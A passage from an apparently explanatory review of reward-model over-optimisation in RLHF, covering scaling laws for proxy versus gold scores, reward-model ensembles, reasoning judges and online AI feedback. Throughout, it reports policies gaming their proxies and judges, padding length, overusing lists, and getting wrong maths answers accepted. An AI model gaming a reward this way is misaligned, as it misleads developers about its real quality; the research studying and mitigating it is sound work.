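The best-of-n formula has passed a stricter test than the RL formula. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000. They chose the RL formula after seeing all the data. The RL formula also has an infinite slope at *d* = 0, so they say it probably fails near the start of training.

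RL moved the policy much further in KL than best-of-n did for the same improvement or the same amount of over-optimisation, so a KL limit that is safe for one method is a poor guide for the other. The two methods look more alike when their gold scores are plotted against the proxy's score, though RL's gold score peaked somewhat higher.

### Why the gold score falls

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the decline by themselves. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. Among responses to which the proxy gives the score *s*, the average gold score is

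$$\mathbb{E}(\text{gold} \mid \text{proxy} = s) = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(\text{gold})}{\text{Var}(\text{gold}) + \text{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in the proxy's score is also a gain in the gold score. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy's, but it keeps rising.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy would learn to reward length. The policy would then write answers longer than any in the data, past the point where extra text helps. In their interpretation, noise lowers α and these failures produce β.

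A KL penalty did not make the proxy more reliable. At a given distance from the starting model, policies trained with a penalty had the same gold score as policies trained without one, but a higher proxy score. Because the penalty widened the gap between the two scores, the researchers left it out of their other runs. The penalty affected the gold score much as stopping early would, since it made training settle at a shorter distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

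Retraining the proxy on the policy's recent responses attacks the cause more directly. If a run covers the distance *d* in *k* equal legs, with a new proxy for each, and α and β stay the same throughout, the RL formula predicts an additional gain of

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

With β = 0.2, *d* = 7.4 and four legs, the formula gives an additional gain of 2.05, which is more than the 1.48 gained from a single proxy. That looks optimistic, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the legs become too short.

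A result from October 2026 also suggests caution. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes retraining a reward model on examples of exploits a policy had found. As before, the score of a policy trained on the new reward model rose and then fell on MindEval, a separate benchmark, while its reward kept rising. The exploits it found were mostly different. This was a single round of retraining, whereas the formula assumes repeated rounds during one run.

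### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Larger proxies delayed over-optimisation. With 90,000 training comparisons and the 1.2-billion-parameter policy, α in the RL formula was nearly the same for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly, by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in the proxy's parameter count. Each such increase also meant that scoring took about ten times as much compute.

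More data also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues checked whether these proxies had received too few updates. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.684, barely below the chance level of 0.693. One pass over 8,000 comparisons, which takes the same number of updates, reduced it to 0.655. The proxies therefore needed new comparisons rather than more training on the old ones. Larger proxies did not need much less data to pass the threshold, though this contradicted other findings inside OpenAI and may be specific to this experiment.

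Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxy reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whether that loss was achieved with a larger model or more data. If so, a team could pay once for more labels instead of running a larger reward model at every training step.

Gao and colleagues compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one to test the effect of policy size. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so it did not over-optimise sooner, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. They saw this with proxies of both 12 million and 3 billion parameters. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both policies were weak by current standards. Gao and colleagues expected that a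 policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model might not follow this pattern.

It may be worth making the proxy larger than the policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used the same design with judges that generate text, and found that a 4-billion-parameter policy still benefited from judges of up to 14 billion parameters.

### The 2026 revision

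Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the KL divergence that the policy may use, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The derivation treats responses as independent draws from a normal distribution of gold rewards with standard deviation σ. *M* comparisons contain at most 2*M* different responses and provide no information about any others. If only a fraction *p* of responses is relevant to a given prompt, the data cover only about 2*pM* useful candidates. The best of *m* normal draws beats the average by at most σ√(2 log *m*), so the gain can't exceed about σ√(2 log(2*pM*)), however far the policy moves. A policy with a KL budget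 of *K* also can't gain more than σ√(2*K*), so the lower of the two limits applies.

The second limit fits the early part of the 2022 best-of-n curve, which rises almost linearly with *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. The first limit is new and links the KL budget to the data. Aouad and colleagues advise letting *K* grow with log(*pM*), because a smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons and a larger one risks over-optimisation. For best-of-n, *K* is close to log *n* − 1, so *n* should grow in proportion to *M*, with ten times as many responses to choose from for ten times as many comparisons.

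Their experiments used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, as the gold oracle. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Another model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons by including more and more of the prompts. For each proxy they found the number of responses, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n selection had the highest gold score on 128 new prompts. They then fitted four formulas to those peaks. For the 0.6-billion proxy, the fits were:

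| Peak gold score grows with | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| √log *M* | 0.992 |
| log *M* | 0.990 |
| √*M* | 0.803 |
| *M* | 0.571 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to *M* or √*M*. The evidence for the square root of the logarithm over the plain logarithm is much weaker. Under the plain logarithm, each of the nine or so doublings between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would add about 11 per cent of the total rise. Under the square root, the first doubling would add 13 per cent and the last just under 10. The two formulas were statistically indistinguishable for the 0.6-billion proxy, while the square root fitted the 1.7- and 4-billion proxies better. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the gold oracle's preference, R² was between 0.95 and 0.96 for the two smaller proxies, and the plain logarithm fitted the smallest one slightly better. The choice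 hardly matters for a developer, since under both formulas each doubling of the data brings an improvement similar to or slightly smaller than the previous one.

The 2026 study also found no sign of the 2,000-comparison threshold, as one smooth curve fitted the results from 600 comparisons upwards. Better pretraining may explain the difference. Even the study's smallest proxy was fifty times the size of the 12-million-parameter model that Gao and colleagues used for most of their data experiments, and it came from a much newer model family.

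Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of the same 8,192 responses that imitates the ideal result of RL with a KL penalty, but they did not train any policies. Real RL can produce responses that the starting model would almost never write, and a proxy is least reliable on those responses. They also used the gold oracle to locate each peak. A team working with human preferences has no such oracle, so it could stop before or after the peak and gain less.

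### Ensembles of small reward models

A developer who can't run a larger reward model can run several small ones and combine their scores. If the models make different mistakes, the others will usually not overrate a response that one of them overrates. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested three ways of combining scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance among the scores. In this invented example, the fifth model greatly overrates response X, and the penalty is half the variance.

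| | Members' scores | Average | Lowest | Average with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response X | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0, 3.0 | 1.40 | 0.9 | 1.08 |
| Response Y | 1.2, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.1 | 1.20 |

The average still picks X, and the other two rules pick Y. If all five members gave X a score of 3.0, every rule would pick X.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm as the gold oracle, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, and proxy reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some experiments they flipped a quarter of the labels, the same rate as in the AlpacaFarm simulator.

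With best-of-n and the 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30 per cent over a typical single proxy, and by about 75 per cent when the labels were noisy. Using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising variance among its scores prevented over-optimisation entirely, even with 12,500 responses to choose from. Averaging the scores still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy.

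Under PPO, the same two rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. So the penalty was more useful here than in the 2022 experiments, though mainly as an addition to a better reward.

Five 44-million-parameter models take about a sixth as much computation to run as one 1.3-billion-parameter model. Coste and colleagues argue that ensembles are also cheaper to create, since a larger reward model needs a larger pretrained model to start from, while an ensemble only needs repeated fine-tuning. That argument is weaker now that free pretrained models come in many sizes. The benefits of ensembles and size added up, as an ensemble of 1.3-billion-parameter proxies still beat a single one. The policy learned more slowly with these larger proxies,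 and they had to double the number of PPO steps. Lower reward variance could cause such a slowdown, but Coste and colleagues did not measure the variance.

Ensemble members can also share most of their weights. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model with three separate output layers on a common network. A policy trained with it reached a gold score similar to that of a policy trained with three complete reward models, and running it took close to the computing resources of a single reward model. Other designs fine-tune a small set of extra weights for each member, or average the members' weights into a single model. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), a comparison found that separate sets of extra weights guard against over-optimisation better than separate output layers.

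### Errors that all the members share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preferences in *Helping or Herding?* and reached a less favourable conclusion about ensembles. They pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). For each task, they fine-tuned each version five times, producing 25 reward models per size. They could then compare ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model with ensembles whose members did not.

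All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But two reward models with different pretraining chose different best responses out of 16 more than half the time, on both summaries and dialogue.

Separate pretraining made the ensembles better. With best-of-n on summaries, the largest reward models produced these win rates over the starting policy, as judged by a still larger T5 reward model:

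| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five members, same pretrained model | 87.3% |
| Five members, different pretrained models | 90.0% |

Under RL, over-optimisation was most common with single reward models and least common with separately pretrained ensembles, though even these did not eliminate it. Eisenstein and colleagues found several behaviours that the policies had learned and that every ensemble member rewarded. In dialogue, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8 per cent in the training data to about half, although people had not preferred lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward was factual consistency, news summaries became short and omitted numbers, which left fewer details that could be wrong.

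In all these cases the policy had moved to responses far from the training data, where the reward models made the same errors. Disagreement is a useful warning only when members make different errors. The shared-network design is probably the most affected, because its members share both their pretraining and most of their weights.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the problem into a formula. If *J* members make errors of equal variance, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the ensemble's average is as accurate as that of

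$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent members. In an audit of models from three families, Afrin and Shihab estimated this number at about 1.5 for ensembles of four. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of members would be worth only 1.8 independent ones.

They also prove that a shared error can't be detected from the members' scores alone. Suppose every member overrates a response by 0.5. The scores would be the same if the response really were 0.5 better and every member had scored it correctly. Only outside evidence about quality can distinguish the two cases.

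GSM8K problems have an answer key, so selections can be checked. When choosing among 32 answers, averaging the scores of five reward models led to a correct selection 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single model (confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat averaging. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3 per cent of the problems, so the result may not carry over to stronger models.

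### The gold oracle's own errors

These experiments count any disagreement with the gold oracle as an error, but the gold oracle is itself a model that makes errors. If it overrates long answers, a proxy that does the same counts as accurate, and a policy that pads its answers counts as improved. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, which captures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels but not between the labels and what people want.

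This may be why Coste and colleagues found ensembles more effective than Eisenstein and colleagues did. Their gold oracle was trained on the preferences of AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers, who tended to prefer longer responses, so it may well have scored longer responses higher too. If so, it would not have penalised an ensemble for sharing that bias. The design can show whether a larger proxy, more data or an ensemble brings the policy closer to the gold oracle. It can't detect mistakes shared by the proxies and the gold oracle, and it probably makes over-optimisation look milder than it would be with human judges.

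Eisenstein and colleagues found direct evidence of such leniency. Their larger T5 grader was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it graded. When they graded the policies again with PaLM 2 Large, which was not trained on that data, they found more over-optimisation under RL. A grader with a different origin is therefore a useful check, but its own mistakes also distort the results. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in the grader cannot be distinguished from an error shared by all members of an ensemble. Their figure of 1.5 effective members may be too low because they used another learned model as the grader.

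Where an answer key exists, using it avoids the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a mathematics policy using the average verdict of four models from different developers, including the policy itself, as the reward. This reward was smoother than one from a single evaluator, but with extended training the policy's true accuracy on GSM8K still rose and then fell while the average verdict kept improving.

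## Experiments with a known target: judges that reason before scoring

The proxies in the previous experiments were reward models. A reasoning judge can compare a response with the request point by point before scoring it, which might make the judge harder for a policy to exploit. In March 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this by replacing the reward models in Gao and colleagues' gold-and-proxy design with judges.

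### How a reasoning judge learns

Developers use two training methods, often one after the other, to bring a judge's verdicts closer to a chosen source of labels. In *distillation*, a stronger judge writes out its reasoning and verdict for many examples, and the smaller judge learns to reproduce that text token by token. In RL, the smaller judge writes its own reasoning and earns a reward if its final verdict matches the label. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes RL with this reward as the dominant approach.

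Three judges from 2025 were trained in different ways. DeepSeek-GRM was trained by RL with rule-based rewards. It writes its own principles for evaluating a response and can combine several verdicts into one. RM-R1 was trained by distillation. J1 was trained with GRPO and rewarded for verdicts that stayed the same when the two responses swapped places. According to Liu, Yu and colleagues, such judges beat ordinary ones on fixed benchmarks, but their developers had not systematically tested them by using them to train policies.

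Normalizing rewards within a group can cancel out small details of the reward. Raychev and colleagues gave their judges 1 point for a correct verdict and a second point if the majority of verdicts was correct in both orders. Within a group, either all correct verdicts receive the bonus or none do. If five of eight verdicts are correct, each correct verdict gets an advantage of 0.77 whether it earned 1 point or 2, because the standard deviation doubles along with the rewards. Raychev and colleagues point out that the bonus therefore had almost no effect.

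Hong and colleagues identify a deeper weakness in rewarding only the verdict. The reward doesn't indicate which part of the judge's reasoning failed. To judge a piece of advice or a story, a model has to choose its criteria and then apply them, and it gets the same zero whether it chose the wrong criterion or applied the right one carelessly. Hong and colleagues instead use the short reasons that human annotators often write next to their labels. The same model is the teacher when it can see the annotator's reason and the student when it can't, and training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's.

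Hong and colleagues analysed 102 verdicts and found that the tokens naming and defining criteria made up 17 per cent of the text but accounted for 44 per cent of the measured difference between teacher and student. On subjective categories, the resulting judges were 2 to 9 percentage points more accurate than judges trained by RL, while on objective categories, such as mathematics and code, the two were about equally accurate.

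### The judges and the policies

Liu, Yu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning setting as the gold oracle. They built their judges from Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, and chose a gold oracle from another developer to avoid favouring them. The gold oracle gave whole-number scores from 0 to 9, which produced about 164,000 training examples. Non-reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score directly. Reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion, first learned to reproduce the gold oracle's reasoning along with its score, and then went through RL. If the gold score is *s* and the judge's score is *ŝ*, the reward in that second stage is

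$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

and an unreadable verdict gets −1. When the gold score is 8, a judge earns 1 for an 8, 0.95 for a 6 and 0.21 for a 0. Suppose a group contains four exact verdicts, three that are off by two points and one that is unreadable. Their advantages are 0.41, 0.33 and −2.64. Nearly all of the update discourages the unreadable output and very little of it rewards precision. This fits the researchers' observation that RL mainly improved the judges' formatting.

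To check the judges before using them, the researchers measured agreement with the gold oracle on 738 examples, using a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{expected}}}$$

For numerical scores, *D* is usually the average squared difference between two sets of scores, and its expected value is what *D* would be on average if the scores were paired at random. Alpha, multiplied by 100, is 100 for identical scores and around 0 for unrelated ones.

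Training on the gold oracle's labels mattered most, raising the non-reasoning 14-billion-parameter judge's score from 41.73 to 87.82. Before training, Qwen3 models agreed with the gold oracle more when they reasoned, except for the smallest, which often skipped it. After training, reasoning made much less difference to agreement.

The researchers then used the judges to train three policies with GRPO: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. These runs used about 117,000 instructions that the judges had not seen, lasted up to 1,200 steps and had no KL penalty. The gold oracle scored the policies on 1,000 held-out instructions at various points during training.

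### Rising and falling gold scores

With non-reasoning judges, the results resembled those of Gao and colleagues. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores peaked and then fell. Larger judges usually produced a higher peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. With that judge and the Llama policy, the gold score still declined at every KL penalty weight tried, from 0.001 to 0.1.

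Policies trained by the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also earned almost the maximum from those judges, but their gold scores kept rising. The rise was slow until between steps 700 and 1,000, then became much faster. Liu, Yu and colleagues took this acceleration as a sign that the policies had discovered an effective way to earn high scores. But under the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, gold scores declined, though less than under the non-reasoning judge of the same size, and from a higher peak.

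A smaller experiment with pairwise judges gave the same result. Of the two 8-billion-parameter judges, the one without reasoning picked the same response as the gold oracle 90.0 per cent of the time, and the one with reasoning did so 94.8 per cent of the time. The Llama policy trained with the reasoning judge did well under the gold oracle, while the one trained with the other judge over-optimised severely.

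### What the successful judges had in common

The researchers changed one part of the recipe at a time to find out why the reasoning judges did better. The table ranks the judges by agreement with the gold oracle.

| Judge | Learned from the gold oracle's | Agreement | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | Scores and rubrics | 89.72 | Declined |
| 8B, 982 tokens of reasoning | Scores and reasoning | 89.34 | Kept rising |
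| 14B, no reasoning | Scores | 87.82 | Declined |
| 8B, 200 tokens of reasoning | Scores and reasoning | 85.99 | Lower on average than with 982 tokens |
| 8B, reasoning, RL only | Scores | 85.99 | Declined |
| 4B, reasoning | Scores and reasoning | 85.94 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning, RL only | Scores | 85.10 | Declined |
| 8B, 43 tokens of reasoning | Scores and reasoning | 79.88 | Declined more severely than with 200 tokens |

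A judge's agreement with the gold oracle poorly predicted how well the policies trained on its feedback performed. The judge with the highest agreement trained policies that got worse, and three judges with agreement of about 86 produced three different results. At 4 billion parameters, skipping the distillation stage lowered agreement by less than one point but removed the whole benefit for the policies.

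Reasoning alone wasn't enough, since the RL-only judges wrote out their reasoning. An untrained Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on also improved the policies only a little, although the scores it gave them rose quickly. The judges that succeeded had learned to reproduce the gold oracle's reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that supervising the judging process may be critical. A possible reason, based on the argument of Hong and colleagues, is that a text to imitate shows the judge which criteria to choose, unlike a reward for the verdict.

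Giving the judge a list of criteria did not have the same effect. The gold oracle wrote a rubric for each instruction, and the 14-billion-parameter judge received it both during its own training and when scoring the policy. Rubrics raised an untrained judge's agreement from 41.73 to 60.90, but they added less than two points to a trained judge's agreement, and the policies over-optimised much as before.

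*Reasoning effort*, the amount of text a judge writes before its verdict, is a property of the oracle that developers can choose. gpt-oss-120b has low, medium and high settings, and the researchers trained one 8-billion-parameter judge on the reasoning from each. For the two lower settings, they kept only examples on which the gold oracle reached the same decision as at the high setting, so that lower effort would change the reasoning the judges learned from without making the labels worse. Policies earned high scores from the 43-token judge sooner than from the 200-token judge but over-optimised more, so a fast-rising reward was a bad sign in this comparison.

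More reasoning was associated with higher gold scores, but the experiment doesn't show which aspect of the reasoning mattered, because the judges differed both in how much they wrote while scoring and in the texts they had learned from. The judge with the shortest reasoning also had fewer training examples, about 125,000 compared with about 165,000 for each of the others, and the filter may have left it with easier examples.

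The successful recipe is hard to reproduce for human preferences because people don't leave a full record of how they reached a judgement. Hong and colleagues used annotators' reasons that were one or two sentences long. A team can distil a strong model's reasoning instead, but the judge then learns that model's preferences.

### Why a high gold score was not enough

The rising gold scores came largely from outputs that the gold oracle and the judge of a public benchmark both overrated.

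The benchmark, Arena-Hard-V2, uses GPT-4.1 to compare a model's responses with those of a fixed baseline. On its creative writing prompts, the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.6 per cent, and the one trained with the pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8. Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model, scored 85.2. The two Qwen policies did not reach that level, which the researchers attribute to the different starting models.

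High scores from a stronger model, or even from two, therefore don't prove that a policy is better. GPT-4.1 was the judge in a different benchmark, with different instructions and pairwise comparisons instead of scores, yet it made the same kind of mistake as the gold oracle. Both models come from OpenAI, so their errors may be more alike than those of models from separate developers. Liu, Yu and colleagues discovered the problem by reading roughly a hundred responses. They then revised the gold oracle's instructions several times, but its scores remained too high.

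This affects the comparison between judges because the gold-and-proxy design can't detect mistakes that the proxy and the gold oracle share. When the policy exploited mistakes specific to a non-reasoning judge, the gold score fell. But a judge that had learned to reason like the gold oracle probably also learned some of its weaknesses, and a policy that exploited those would score well with both. The experiment is therefore good evidence that distilled reasoning judges stay closer to the gold oracle under heavy optimisation, but much weaker evidence that they would train a policy that people prefer.

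A team training a policy therefore can't rely on the gap between the two curves alone to detect problems. Reading responses from several points in the run takes little work compared with the run itself, and a good time to do it is when the score suddenly starts rising faster. Liu, Yu and colleagues recommend against relying on a single judge or benchmark. They also suggest updating the judge's instructions during development and training the judge on examples that exploit it.

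### A contrary result from creative writing

In October 2026, Raychev and colleagues reported almost the opposite ranking. Their policies wrote short stories. Their gold oracle was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two stories received more votes on Reddit, and it was right on 79 per cent of held-out pairs. They used its verdicts to train Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The *answer-only* judges learned to give the verdict directly, and the *thinking* judges learned by GRPO to reason first. The judges then supplied preferences for online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories during training.

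At every size, the thinking judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories. But the answer-only judges trained the policy with the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. The average difference in peak was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67 per cent of the time, as judged by the gold oracle. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in five of the eight comparisons. The policies trained by thinking judges also lost more after their peak, 130 points on average compared with 60 for those trained by answer-only judges.

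More training could make a judge less effective for training a policy. A 4-billion-parameter thinking judge's accuracy rose from 79.2 per cent after 250 steps to 82.3 per cent after 300, but the 250-step version produced the better policy.

The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Raychev and colleagues' gold oracle gave only verdicts, so their thinking judges had no gold reasoning to imitate. This matches the earlier study's RL-only judges, which also failed. Raychev and colleagues did try distilling reasoning from an ordinary Qwen3-32B into a 4-billion-parameter judge, but accuracy reached only 64.7 per cent, compared with 83.2 per cent for GRPO, so they did not use distillation for the main runs. The results still differ in that policies trained by RL-only judges in the earlier study declined in a similar way to those trained by non-reasoning judges, while in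 the later study the thinking judges were usually worse.

The choice of gold oracle may explain part of this. In each study, the best-performing judges were those most like the gold oracle: they had copied its reasoning in Liu, Yu and colleagues' study, and they answered directly, as it did, in Raychev and colleagues' study. Raychev and colleagues say this may explain their own result, since their gold oracle and answer-only judges could share preferences that people don't have. They had a larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from the policies' peaks. It chose the answer-only side 42 times, which is too close to half to settle the question.

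The stories give another reason to doubt the ratings. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94 per cent of the stories from the answer-only policy's peak began with the same line. The gold oracle compared stories in pairs, so it could not penalise a policy for repeating an opening across stories.

The studies also differ in task, training algorithm and how each kind of judge was trained. A decisive experiment would train both kinds of judge on the same labels and have people grade the resulting policies, or at least use several gold oracles of both kinds. Neither study justifies a general rule that reasoning makes a judge better or worse as a source of reward.

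### Checking judges against an answer key

Mathematics problems have known answers, so they avoid the dispute over the gold oracle. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K problems, using 12 pairings of policy and judge. The judges saw the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer. They wrote no reasoning, and the reward came from the probabilities they assigned to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether the answer was correct.

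The judges accepted a growing share of answers while the policies' accuracy stayed flat or fell. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, the smaller policy's acceptance rate on held-out problems rose from 57 to 91 per cent, while its accuracy fell from 33 to 25 per cent. Wang also trained both policies with the answer key as the reward. The larger one gained 5.4 percentage points, which shows that the judges had limited its improvement. The smaller one made no clear gain even with the answer key, so the judges alone don't explain its flat accuracy.

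Wang measured how deeply a policy exploited a judge by the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted late in training, adjusted for the share it accepted at the start:

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

The false positive rate (FPR) is the proportion of wrong answers that the judge accepts. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge and the smaller policy, the FPR rose from 16 to 47 per cent, so *h* was 0.37. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, it rose from 45 to 99 per cent, so *h* was 0.98.

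Judges that were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones before training were exploited less deeply. The correlation was −0.69, though with only 12 pairings the confidence interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14. Agreement predicted little in the table above, and the difference may come from the choice of judges. Wang used general models that had no training as judges and varied widely in ability, while almost all of Liu, Yu and colleagues' judges had been trained on the gold oracle's labels and agreed with it at rates within a few points of each other. Wang also limits the finding to untrained judges, citing other research in which more accurate verifiers remained exploitable, especially after fine-tuning.

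Within each model family, the larger judge held up better, as the larger non-reasoning judges did in the March study. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) similarly found that weakening a judge made a policy exploit it sooner. Size did not predict the results across families. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, *h* was 0.37 for the Qwen2.5 judge, 0.67 for Llama-3.1 and 0.85 for OLMo-2 when each trained the smaller policy. Each pairing had only two to four runs, and an AI agent ran the computations and wrote the paper under Wang's direction, so the exact values need independent confirmation.

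## Experiments that change only the judge

Wang's experiment varied the policy as well as the judge. A simpler design keeps the starting policy, prompts, algorithm and number of steps the same across training runs and changes only the reward model or judge. Any difference between the trained policies then comes from that change or from chance. Distinguishing the two requires several runs with each reward model or judge, but most of the studies below report only one.

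Even an experiment that changes only the judge changes several things at once. A 235-billion-parameter judge may differ from an 8-billion-parameter one in developer, training data, strictness and preference for long answers, as well as in size. Two additional runs make the results easier to interpret. A run with random rewards shows how much the policy changes when the reward carries no information, and a run with an answer key, where one exists, shows how much a correct reward could have achieved.

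Researchers can also change the judge to test whether a ranking of training methods holds. In the 2024 summarisation experiments, two methods swapped places in the ranking when GPT-4o-mini replaced the Skywork reward model. The experiments compared methods under each judge, so they don't show which judge led to the better summariser.

### Annotators of three sizes

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made DPO an online method. At each step the current policy generates two responses, a judge (called the annotator in the paper) picks the better one, and DPO updates the policy on that pair. The judge evaluates each pair in both orders, and the program averages the results.

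The experiment trained PaLM 2 Extra-Small to summarise Reddit posts, using PaLM 2 models of three sizes as annotators. Gemini Pro, a different Google model, compared the resulting policies with four others: the supervised starting model, a policy trained by ordinary DPO on a fixed set of human preferences, an RLAIF policy and an RLHF policy. The table gives the win rate of each online policy.

| Annotator | Against the starting model | Against offline DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
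|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-Small | 82.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 50.4% |
| Small | 86.9% | 46.7% | 52.5% | 63.9% |
| Large | 95.2% | 82.1% | 82.4% | 87.5% |

The annotator's size mattered a great deal. An annotator the same size as the policy still improved it, but only the policy trained with the largest annotator beat offline DPO. Human raters also scored that policy highest, giving it an average of 3.95 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 3.46 for offline DPO and 3.41 for the policy trained with the smallest annotator.

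These results seem to contradict Lee and colleagues, who used the same family of models on the same task and found that training with the smallest labeller gave a policy nearly as good as training with the largest. The choice of opponent may explain part of the difference. Lee and colleagues compared both policies with the supervised model, and each won about 70 per cent of the time. In the table above, the gap between the smallest and largest annotators is 13 points against the supervised model and 46 points against offline DPO. Nearly any policy can beat a weak opponent, so win rates against one separate good policies poorly. The training methods also differed, since Lee and colleagues put a reward model between the labeller and the policy.

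The larger gain in the annotator's accuracy did not produce the larger improvement in the policy. Lee and colleagues found that the annotator's agreement with people rose by 11 points from Extra-Small to Small and by only 4 from Small to Large, but the policy improved much more from Small to Large.

A weak annotator could also help a policy larger than itself. When PaLM 2 Small was trained to give helpful replies, the Extra-Small annotator produced a policy that beat the starting model 77 per cent of the time and offline DPO 59 per cent of the time. With the Large annotator, these win rates were 92 and 89 per cent. Guo and colleagues suggest that a weak annotator can help because picking the better of two responses is easier than writing a good one.

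Guo and colleagues also compared a judge with a reward model. They trained one policy by online DPO with the reward model from their RLAIF baseline, which was trained on PaLM 2 Large's labels, and compared it with the policy that PaLM 2 Large had supervised directly. The reward model's policy won less than 30 per cent of the comparisons, as judged by Gemini Pro. This is consistent with the advantage that Lee and colleagues found for direct scoring, and Guo and colleagues also attribute the gap to the reward model staying fixed while the policy changes.

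Length complicates all of these comparisons because online DPO with the largest annotator produced much longer responses, which both people and models tend to prefer. Guo and colleagues grouped the summaries by length and found that people still rated this policy's summaries higher than the other methods' at the same length. They did not report this check for the smaller annotators.

### The same judge with different instructions

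Guo and colleagues changed only the judge's instructions. They trained three policies on the helpfulness task, all with PaLM 2 Large as the annotator. They asked it to prefer helpful responses for the first policy, helpful and short responses for the second, and helpful and very short responses for the third.

| The annotator's instructions | Average response | Human rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
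| Prefer helpful responses | about 120 tokens | 4.08 |
| Prefer helpful and short responses | about 90 tokens | 3.72 |
| Prefer helpful and very short responses | about 40 tokens | 3.26 |

Changing a few words in the judge's prompt cut the policy's responses to a third of their length. The shorter responses were less helpful, though even the shortest improved on the supervised model's. To get the same control from a reward model, a team would have to collect new preferences and retrain it.

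The experiment also shows that a judge's existing preferences pass directly to the policy. The annotator in the first row had no instruction to prefer long answers, but the policy trained on its feedback wrote far longer answers than the supervised model did. If a developer's instructions don't mention length, the policy learns whatever length preference the judge already has.

### A fluent policy from a disfluent judge

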